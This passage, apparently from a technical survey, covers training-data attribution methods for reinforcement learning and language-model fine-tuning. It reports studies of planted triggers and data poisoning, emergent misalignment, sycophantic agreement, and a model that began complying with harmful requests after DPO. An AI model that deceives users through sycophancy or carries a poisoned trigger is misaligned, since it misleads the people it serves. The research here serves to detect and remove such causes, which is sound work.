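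The share of responses with negative scores grew during training, so the buffer shrank and later steps ran faster. Training stops when no positive scores remain. The process depends on the validation set, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in it make the scores less accurate.

### Choosing which problems to practise

Generating responses is often the slowest part of training a reasoning model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, measured about 320 seconds to generate a batch of responses with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for a forward and backward pass. Scoring a problem by generating new answers to it would therefore use up much of the time that skipping bad problems saves.

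Their method, CROPI, has the starting model answer every training problem several times and stores the answers. To score a problem later, it computes the gradient that the *current* model would get from those old answers:

ĝ = average over answers and tokens of [ ∇ρ · Â ].

ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, and Â is the answer's GRPO advantage among the stored answers. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for a small set of validation problems, which measures how closely their directions match and ignores their lengths. With several validation sets, CROPI ranks the problems separately for each and adds up one divided by each rank. It then trains on the top 10% with GRPO for 100 or 200 steps and scores all the problems again.

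On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all 47,000 problems, and was about 2.2 times faster when the time for scoring was included. The gain in accuracy was small: after 1,000 steps, the model scored 70.26% on the tests that CROPI targeted, compared with 69.42% for training on all the problems and 68.04% for training on a random 10% in each phase. Zhu and colleagues took the validation problems from the same benchmarks as the targeted tests, but excluded these problems from the results.

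They also compared the stored-answer gradients with gradients from fresh answers, using 50 problems and the model after 200 steps. For 40 of the problems, the two gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.6. But when they used each kind of gradient to find the five problems most similar to a given one, the two lists shared only 28.8% of their entries. This is better than the 10% or so expected by chance, and apparently good enough to speed up training, but it is a weak basis for saying that a particular problem taught the model something.

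Problems that the starting model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly get no score, because their GRPO advantages are all zero. A problem that was too hard for the starting model therefore stays unscored even when the current model could learn from it.

### Does a useful filter explain the agent?

These filters speed up learning, but a filter can do this if the records it discards are worse on average than the ones it keeps. The speedup therefore does not show that the scores identify which experiences shaped the agent, because an explanation has to be right about particular records and about the behaviour in question.

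Suppose a faulty sensor gives random rewards to 200 of a buffer's 2,048 records. Discarding most of those records would help the robot learn almost any task faster. But their scores wouldn't explain why the robot takes the long branch, because random rewards don't push it consistently towards either branch. Beating random filtering therefore doesn't show that the scores explain the robot's choice, since a detector of noisy gradients would also beat random filtering.

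In experiments by Liu and colleagues, filtering with scores from TracIn, the method behind IIF, helped even though the scores were poor predictors of what removing records would do. In two-round retraining tests, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.055 ± 0.102 for Ant and 0.138 ± 0.037 for HalfCheetah, yet filtering cut the data needed by about 14% and 42%, respectively. The scores may be more accurate within one round. Nautiyal found another reason for caution in a language model, where ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target behaviour, did about as well as scores aimed at the behaviour.

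TracIn's formula introduces another error because it assumes plain gradient descent, while most large models train with Adam or AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step using past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effect of this mismatch in ordinary supervised training, using a more elaborate method that also follows an example's effect through later updates. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the scores' correlation with true leave-one-out effects was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate, when the method assumed plain gradient descent, and between 0.28 and 0.67 when it accounted for AdamW. Hu and colleagues used plain gradient descent for most of their small environments but Adam for the toxicity task, so one of their largest reductions in run time came from scores with this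 extra error.

Hu and colleagues say that their scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation". They attribute this partly to TracIn and mainly to the circular dependency between the agent and its data. That dependency doesn't apply within a single round, so an engineer could test the scores directly. The engineer would restore the policy from the start of the round, set one record's weight to zero, repeat the updates with the same batches, and measure the change in the log-probability of the action. In FrozenLake, one round of updates took about 2 seconds, so testing all 2,048 records would take about 70 minutes. Testing the 256 responses in a round of the toxicity task would take about six hours. Hu and colleagues removed only groups of records and measured only the effect on return, so the action scores behind the three phases in Highway still need this test.

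## Following an experience across several rounds

An experience that looks harmful in its own round can still help the agent later. Liu and colleagues found this in Lunar Lander by removing single experiences from training and measuring the effect after different numbers of rounds. They show two experiences that appeared harmful at first but proved beneficial over a longer period, and report others that went from beneficial to harmful. One-round scores also tended to be too high for experiences from late in an episode.

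Two chosen examples show that reversals happen, but not how often. Part of the change may also come from the target function, which uses data from the policy at the end of the period. With a longer period, the same experience is therefore evaluated on different states.

### Carrying a small change forward

Liu and colleagues want to find a leave-one-out effect called *RL-LOO*. They remove one use of an experience from one batch, let the changed agent continue training and collecting its own data, and compare the target at the end. The target is the stand-in for return used in one-round scoring, now calculated with the final policy's data and critic. If the advantages are exact and the change is small enough, RL-LOO approximately equals the change in the agent's expected return. Rege notes in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) that an earlier workshop paper by four members of the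 team kept the later data fixed instead of letting the changed agent collect its own.

Retraining for every experience would take far too long, so the RL-IF method estimates the effect by following a small shift in the parameters. Let d be the shift that the experience causes, η the learning rate, b the batch size, and g(z) the direction in which experience z pushes the parameters.

1. *The experience's own update.* The shift starts as d = (η / b) · g(z).
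2. *Later updates in the same round.* Each one changes the shift to A·d, where A = I − η·C. I is the identity matrix, and C is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that batch.
3. *Updates in later rounds.* Each one changes the shift to A·d + B·d₀, where d₀ is the shift at the start of that round and B = η · average of [ g(x) · ∇log π(x)ᵀ ] over the experiences x in the batch.
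4. *The end of training.* The score is ∇f · d, where ∇f is the gradient of the target.

The A term covers later updates, in which a shifted policy gets a slightly different gradient from the same data. The B term covers data collection. Multiplying ∇log π(x) by d₀ gives the change in the log-probability of the action in x, and g(x) is what the agent learns from x.

Suppose one experience has raised the delivery robot's log-odds of taking the long branch by 0.1, from even odds. The next round has a single update with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, so A is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and 0.08 of the shift remains. The batch holds a long trip that pushes the log-odds by +2 and a short trip that pushes them by −1. Raising the log-odds by one unit raises the log-probability of the long branch by about 0.5 and lowers that of the short branch by about 0.5. B is then 0.1 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5)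 / 2 = 0.075. Multiplying B by the original shift of 0.1 adds 0.0075, which brings the shift to 0.0875. Most of the original shift carries over, and the data-collection term is small here because it contains the learning rate.

RL-IF starts with the target's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the updates. It can therefore score every experience in one pass, whereas following a separate shift for each one would still be slow.

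Liu and colleagues test a full version and an updates-only version that drops B. Even the full version leaves out part of the data-collection effect, because in practice it uses only the probability of each action given the state. For example, a robot that takes the long branch more often also sees more of the long corridor, but the formula doesn't include this change in which states the robot visits.

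### Comparing predictions with retraining

Because noise usually hides the effect of a single experience, Liu and colleagues removed large groups and calculated a *linear datamodeling score*, a measure from *TRAK* (2023). They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 experiences from two consecutive training rounds. For each subset, they added up the attribution scores to predict the effect of removing it. They then retrained without the subset 32 times, collecting new data with the changed policy, and averaged the results. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. If the predicted ranks of four subsets are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the measured ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, the score is 0.6. With three random seeds, the test required 9,600 retraining runs per task.

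| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, updates only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF does better than TracIn, but correlations near 0.2 are weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ranks. If the predicted and measured effects are roughly bell-shaped, a method with this correlation can compare two subsets and pick the one with the larger effect about 56 or 57 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing, which is far too unreliable for an engineer to identify which experience taught a robot to turn left.

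Some of the weakness may come from the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that noise in retraining pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ / R),

where R is the number of retraining runs per subset and λ is the variance from retraining noise divided by the variance between subsets. In their three supervised tasks, λ was between 0.19 and 3.43. With 32 runs per subset, even 3.43 would lower the correlation by only about 5%. For a true correlation of 0.5 to show up as 0.2, λ would have to be about 170. Reinforcement learning is noisier than supervised learning, so a high value is possible, and Liu and colleagues could estimate it from the runs they already have.

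Adding up scores also assumes that the experiences' effects add up. In the settings listed for Ant and HalfCheetah, one round collects 4,096 experiences, so each subset would be half the data from two rounds. A method could correctly predict the effect of removing any one experience and still mispredict the effect of removing that many together.

RL-IF did much better in an easier test, where Liu and colleagues removed single experiences and kept all later data fixed. Its predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects, and the correlation fell only slowly as the test grew from one round to five. TracIn did well over one round but not over longer periods. This is good evidence that following a shift through later updates works, at least when the data don't change.

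### Why changed data seemed to matter so little

Accounting for changes in data collection added almost nothing on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the bandit examples showed that these changes can reverse the sign of an experience's influence. The results can both be right because the robot tests gave the effect little opportunity to build up.

With only two rounds, an experience from the first round can change one later buffer, and an experience from the second can't change any. But two rounds are enough for the reversal that Rege proves, so the test's short length can't be the whole explanation, and the size of the updates matters too.

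Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the full and updates-only calculations. After n later rounds, the gap is at most

(e^α · n^α − 1) × (the largest effect that the updates alone could have).

α rises with the learning rate, the size of the gradients, the curvature and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters. If α is 0.1, the limit is 18% after two rounds and 30% after five. If α is 1, the limit is 444% after two rounds, which rules out very little.

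The proof requires that the gradients, the curvature and the policy's sensitivity stay bounded, and that the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the experience. The curvature multiplied by the learning rate and the number of updates in the first later round must also be less than 1. The first bandit breaks this last condition, because its curvature after a good pull is 199 and its learning rate is 0.03, which gives 5.97. At a learning rate of 0.003, where replay and recollection nearly agreed, the product is 0.6.

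Ant also breaks the condition. Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of about 2,400 at a learning rate of 0.0001, which allows at most four updates in that round, but the listed settings make 20 passes over each buffer. The theorem therefore can't explain the result on Ant. A more likely reason is that Ant's training used a strong penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so one round's experiences could change the next round's data only slightly.

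Even where the limit applies, the effects of particular experiences can still change sign. The limit bounds the gap relative to the largest effect the updates could have, but many experiences have an effect so close to zero that a small correction is enough to reverse it.

The result was different in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher than in Ant and the listed settings had no penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single experiences over two rounds, with new data collection. The full version's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.687 ± 0.041, compared with 0.461 ± 0.161 for updates only and 0.538 ± 0.165 for TracIn. The wide error ranges leave some doubt about the improvement, but we would expect one when larger policy changes lead to larger changes in the data.

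To explain the difference between tasks, Liu and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the policy's sensitivity and divide by the curvature. The result is about 18,000 times larger for FrozenLake than for Ant. Most of that gap comes from the curvature, since the other two factors together differ only tenfold. But higher curvature makes the theorem's limit looser, so this ratio isn't a test of the theorem. With only three tasks, the ratio is at best a rough guide to when the full version is worth the extra work.

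### Errors from the optimiser and from distance

Like TracIn, RL-IF assumes plain gradient descent, but the listed settings for Ant and HalfCheetah use Adam. This could be another reason for the low correlations on those tasks.

Deng and colleagues sorted such errors by source: mismatches between the formula and the actual training setup, approximations in the formula, and rounding and hardware. Rounding and hardware caused only small errors. The most important mismatch was in the optimiser.

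Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so an example continues to push the parameters after its own update. Because Adam also rescales each parameter's step, removing one example changes how far the model moves in response to other examples. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows both effects for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at about three times the memory and computation. They then removed single examples from one update, replayed the rest of training, and compared the measured effects with the predictions:

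| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |

The formula has to match the optimiser, so the AdamW formula is not better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained another small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047.

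Even the right formula can fail, as the first row shows. It treats the effect of a small change as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps. The errors also build up over the remaining updates, so predictions are best for examples used near the end of training. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the size of this error for each example without retraining, and in four tests their estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error.

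They didn't test reinforcement learning, where the changing data could add further errors. Still, their results suggest rerunning the Ant and HalfCheetah tests with a version of RL-IF derived for Adam. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the optimiser.

### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues also use the scores to filter training data, in a method called RINSE:

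1. Train normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average return falls.
2. Score every experience from those rounds with the updates-only version of RL-IF, using the last policy to define the target.
3. Discard a set share of the experiences with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the period and retrain it on the remaining recorded data.
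5. Continue from the retrained policy.

The retraining step is a replay, with an extra penalty that limits how far the agent drifts from the policies it passes through.

Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with standard PPO and with IIF, the one-round filter. The table shows the data and time each filter needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of standard PPO's best return, averaged over the three levels, with standard PPO as 100%:

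| Task | Data, RINSE | Data, IIF | Time, RINSE | Time, IIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 74.9% | 86.3% | 103.0% | 110.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 45.4% | 57.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| LunarLander | 49.8% | 52.6% | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 47.1% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 94.9% |
| Hopper | 63.9% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 94.5% |
| FrozenLake | 53.5% | 64.2% | 116.3% | 133.4% |

RINSE needed less data than standard PPO on all six tasks. The paper reports an average saving of 42.8%, though the figures in its table average about 44%. RINSE took longer than PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and also on Hopper when Liu and colleagues counted only the 100% level. Scoring and retraining made each round 62% to 128% longer. RINSE is therefore most useful when collecting data is expensive, as on a physical robot, and less useful in a fast simulator.

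On Ant and HalfCheetah, the benefit of looking further ahead levelled off at about five rounds, and the longest periods sometimes did slightly worse. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used attribution to choose training examples for a digit classifier. The best distance to look ahead was 5 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Discarding too many experiences also hurt performance. On HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the experiences with negative scores led to a lower final return than no filtering.

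Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, using periods of two rounds. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one. The comparison with IIF may favor RINSE, because both filters used a discard setting of 10%, while Hu and colleagues had IIF discard about half of the responses in their version of the task. On automatic measures, RINSE's text was at least as fluent and varied as the unfiltered model's at the same level of toxicity.

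## Testing an attribution against a known cause

An experimenter can test an attribution method by teaching the agent something through chosen experiences, then checking whether the method finds them. This is useful because faster training doesn't prove that the method found the right experiences, and checking its scores by retraining can take thousands of runs. Nautiyal ran this kind of test on a language model trained by GRPO and released the test as *BehaviorTrace*.

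### Planting a word

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Rewards can't reinforce a word the model never writes, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned it for 200 steps on ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four groups of four answers. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the answers could earn an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. The answers that earned the bonus are the known cause, and they make up about 9% of all answers in the GRPO run.

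At the end of training, Nautiyal gave the model 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the model produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of them.

Some of this behaviour comes from the ten supervised examples, so Nautiyal had to confirm that the bonus mattered too. The evidence comes from an earlier, closely matched set of runs, in which the bonus lasted throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts cut the share of prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, or seven, three and six of the 20 prompts. A drop of three prompts would be weak evidence by itself, but the share fell on all three seeds, and removing equally many random unrewarded rollouts didn't change it on any of them. However, these runs predate the checks that Nautiyal added to catch restarted or incomplete training.

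### Finding the steps but not the rollouts

The methods under test compare the gradient from training with a target gradient, the direction that makes QZXBT more likely. They include TracIn, a simplified version of TRAK, and *GAS*, which divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced GAS in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) because examples that a model already predicts confidently have small gradients, and so look uninfluential regardless of what the model learned from them.

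Nautiyal added a control with no target at all, which ranks training steps by the size of their gradients. Each method picked as many rollouts as there were rewarded ones, and its score is the share of its picks that had earned the bonus:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
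| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random, from the early steps | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. The last row shows that someone who knew only that the cause lay in the first 200 steps would have beaten every method on every seed by picking rollouts from those steps at random.

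Gradient size does well because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose one answer in a group of four earns the 8-point bonus and the answers are otherwise equal. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with a 1-point bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups with varying rewards on a similar scale, while a group with equal rewards adds nothing to the gradient. A step's gradient size therefore roughly tracks how many of its four groups had varying rewards. The bonus made rewards vary, so large gradients marked the steps where it was active, regardless of what it taught the model.

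Changing the algorithm might not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that skips the division, because dividing gives the largest advantages to groups that are nearly unanimous. Without the division, the advantages in this example would be +6 and −2, and the planted groups could stand out even more.

Nautiyal recorded one gradient per step, which also limited what any method could achieve. All 16 rollouts in a step got the same score whether or not they had earned the bonus, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would score only 0.55 to 0.58. Within the early steps, no method differed from chance by more than about 0.03. The experiment could therefore show which steps trained the model, but not which rollouts taught it the word.

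The one-round method of Hu and colleagues scored zero on all three seeds. The method only applies within one round, and Nautiyal's version picks rollouts from the end of training, hundreds of steps after the last bonus, so the zero isn't evidence that the method works badly. A fair test would apply it to a round when the bonus was active.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Comparing individual rollouts requires a separate gradient for each. The training logs didn't contain the text of the answers, so Nautiyal generated new ones from the model at step 100. Nautiyal then tested whether a method ranked answers containing QZXBT above other answers to the same prompt. The score, *AUC*, is the probability that the method correctly orders two answers to the same prompt when only one contains QZXBT, so random guessing scores 0.5.

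By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the answers contained QZXBT, and the model gave a lower probability to answers without it. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which Nautiyal calls *fluency*, could therefore predict whether the answer contained the word without using any gradients. In one set of answers from seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and GAS 0.669. On all three seeds, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same answers.

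Nautiyal then subtracted the part of each score that fluency could explain. The target also changed, to the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except for the planted word. The AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS (direction) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

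A researcher who ran only seed 1 would conclude that direction works and size doesn't, while one who ran only seed 0 would conclude the opposite. When Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from the same seed-1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they account only for variation within one set of answers.

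Supervised training has this problem too. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping the order of just two images. The image that originally came first had a high influence score before the swap and a much lower one after it. They propose treating influence as a statistical test, in which they train many times with and without the data and measure how easily the two versions can be told apart by their results. If the two sets of results form bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, a run from the version with the higher average will have the higher result about 76% of the time when compared with a run from the other.

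The final shares in Nautiyal's three main runs were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, which have a standard deviation of 0.3. With that much variation, a test would need about 16 runs with the experiences and 16 without to reliably detect a change of 0.3. Using the same seeds for both versions could reduce the number, but only if runs with the same seed stay similar.

### One signal that held up

Nautiyal also calculated the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens in the answer. Its cosine similarity with a target built from places where the model had written the word itself was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on the three seeds.

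A target with QZXBT at the start of a reply gave −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The model usually writes the word in the middle of a sentence, and a token's gradient depends on the text before it, so a target built in the wrong context can point away from the behaviour. Scoring whole answers also hides the signal, because the planted word makes up only a few of their tokens.

Nautiyal calls this result a lead, not a validated method. Both gradients in the comparison come from the same word, so some similarity is expected. The next test would be whether token-level scores can separate the rewarded rollouts from the others.

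### A procedure for checking a method

Nautiyal's checklist covers most of the following steps. The first step comes from the removal experiment, and the last applies the same idea to the method's own selections.

1. *Confirm the planted cause.* Retrain without the planted experiences, and again without equally many random ones. Go on only if the first changes the behaviour more than the second.
2. *Check that success is possible.* Calculate the score for random picks and the best score that the recorded gradients allow. If these are 0.47 and 0.58, record gradients in more detail.
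3. *Check that the gradients include the behaviour.* An early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and missed QZXBT entirely. The corrected version gives every parameter a random sign and adds it to one of 65,536 totals, which approximately preserves inner products.
4. *Build the target from the model's own answers*, with the behaviour in its usual context.
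5. *Compare the method with simple rivals.* These should include gradient size, fluency and a random pick from the same part of training.
6. *Repeat the whole test* with several seeds and several sets of generated answers, and report the variation between them.
7. *Remove the method's top picks and retrain*, again with random removal as a control.

The results come from one modestly sized model and one algorithm. The tests on individual answers used a single checkpoint and new answers instead of the original rollouts. In those tests, GAS was the only targeted method that Nautiyal tested with the fluency control. The behaviour also started from supervised examples.

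A planted word is also an artificial target, because searching the answers for QZXBT and checking their rewards would nearly reproduce the list of causes. That list may also omit some real causes. When one answer in a group of four earns the bonus, the other three get negative advantages. If those three lack QZXBT, training the model away from them also makes the word more likely, but a method that identified them as causes would lose points.

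### A planted cause that attribution did find

Gradient methods can pass this kind of test. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions with ordinary supervised training. About a tenth of the examples had a trigger in a particular kind of context and a wrong answer. Other examples had the same trigger in different contexts with correct answers, so searching for the trigger wouldn't isolate the poisoned ones. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9% of the time when the trigger appeared in the chosen context.

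Li and colleagues then removed 500 examples, as many as they had poisoned, and retrained:

| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Largest gradients | 8.5% | 80.8% |
| TracIn, target: loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, target: wrong answer's lead over the next choice | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, target: wrong answer's raw score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
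| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Gradient size did not help identify the planted examples here, probably because nothing in this training linked them to large gradients, as GRPO's group scaling did. The result depended on the choice of target, because averaging over a whole response dilutes the signal from the answer, which is only a small part of the response.

Removing three-quarters of the poison worked as well as removing all of it, but another method removed 22% and the attack success rate stayed at 79.5%. A method that finds a minority of the true causes can therefore look like a complete failure in a removal test. A method that succeeds on one model may also do much worse on another. On a scale where a random ranking scores about 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1, TracIn with its best target scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B and 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B.

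### When the cause is spread out

Experimenters test a method by planting a cause in a limited set of examples, but causes that arise naturally can be spread much more widely across the data. Two studies of *direct preference optimization* (DPO) show the difference. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

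Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault that appeared by itself in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they came with an instruction such as a word limit. The researchers traced this without gradients:

1. They collected prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both responses through the earlier model, averaged its internal activations over each, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean difference over these prompts is the *probe*.
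2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's average activations from those of the accepted one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the probe.

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, and leaving out responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote them cut it by 84%. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused, so a person could see why these pairs mattered. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge at 30,000 removals, but both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals.

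*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a different fault. A model shows *sycophantic agreement* when it gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of this behaviour rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, and removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs didn't lower it. The training data contained no clear instance of the behaviour. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for something the model had missed.

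Blank and colleagues found a cause of sycophancy by changing the dataset as a whole. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the accepted response and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels produced 0.6%. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough for the full effect, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without changing the result.

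No single pair matters much, as with the delivery robot's hundred slips, so an engineer who finds no influential examples should try removing or swapping whole sources.

Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of several open models and found that it was largely in place before preference training, which often had little or no effect on it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Blank and colleagues themselves measured a slight fall in sycophancy during DPO in another model, Tülu 3. It makes sense to check whether a behaviour changed during a training stage before searching that stage's data for the cause.

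### Related documents that don't teach the behaviour

A method can also find data that clearly relate to a behaviour but don't produce it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which models become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. They identified patterns in the models' activations that could cause this effect when strengthened, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each pattern. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination.

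Fine-tuning on a pattern's top 1,000 documents strengthened that pattern in 21 of 23 cases, but the harmful behaviour didn't follow. When the researchers turned the human-written documents into prompts and responses, at most 4.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material made 10.4% of the largest model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for responses based on random documents. The content therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

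Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. They don't know whether these documents were in the models' original training data, and they tested the effect of adding documents but not of removing them.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing training examples in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, with 12 retraining runs per condition. A model trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. The influence scores ranked the examples usefully, but no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment, and training on a random 5% of the data was enough to produce the full effect.

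### Passing the planted test and failing afterwards

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran both kinds of test with largely the same methods. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half the mixture. Without removal, 18.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Random removal lowered this to 13.9%, a gradient method to 12.2%, a probe to 2.7% and a language-model judge to zero.

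Another test used habits that OLMo 3 7B picks up during fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet the model kept using the phrase as often as before. The exception was that filtering made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

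Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model most of these habits and that fine-tuning merely brought them out. In support of this, the habits also appeared when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, though some were weaker and refusal didn't increase at all. Training on an unrelated part of the data is therefore a useful check before computing any influence scores. If the behaviour still appears, removing the examples that resemble it is unlikely to get rid of it.

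## What the explanations show about an agent's objective

Suppose the wet patch in the delivery robot's building was always on the short branch, and the robot now moves to a building where the patch is on the long branch. The robot's "objective" could mean the reward the designer wrote, with its 4-point penalty for a slip. It could also mean the rewards the critic predicts, such as −2 for slips on the short branch, or the goal the policy pursues in the new building, which might be to avoid wet floors or to take the longer branch.

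Component values divide the critic's predictions among the reward components the designer defined. Influence scores connect those predictions, or the policy's actions, to the training data. Both habits led to the same trips and the same rewards in the old building, so neither kind of explanation is enough to determine which habit the robot learned. Watching the robot in the new building would help determine this, because a robot that avoids wet floors would switch to the short branch.

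### Moving points between components

The designer's terms are themselves a choice. Grimm and Singh point out that any task has an "endless array of different decompositions". To make a new one, take any function h of the state and action, subtract it from one component and add it to another:

new delivery reward = delivery reward − h

new energy reward = energy reward + h

The total reward stays the same at every step, and so do the action values and the best policy. Only the component values change, by the expected discounted sum of h.

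Take the robot that preferred one route because delivery and time together outweighed the costs. Suppose this route ends at a door with a charging point, and the designer decides to count part of the reward for arriving there as energy regained. If that part is worth 4 points after discounting, the differences between the routes become:

| | Delivery | Time | Comfort | Energy | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
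| Original split | +5 | +3 | +1 | −6 | −1 | +2 |
| After moving 4 points | +1 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Time is now the main reason for the choice. Delivery drops out of the minimal sufficient explanation because it ties with comfort and comes later in the alphabet. The robot behaves exactly as before. A designer could turn these differences into any five numbers that add up to +2 by relabelling the points for the first step alone, as long as the robot never returns to the same state.

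Potential-based shaping terms are an exception. Moving one from the delivery component to the energy component changes each component's value by an amount that is the same for every action in a given state, so the change cancels when we subtract one action's value from another's.

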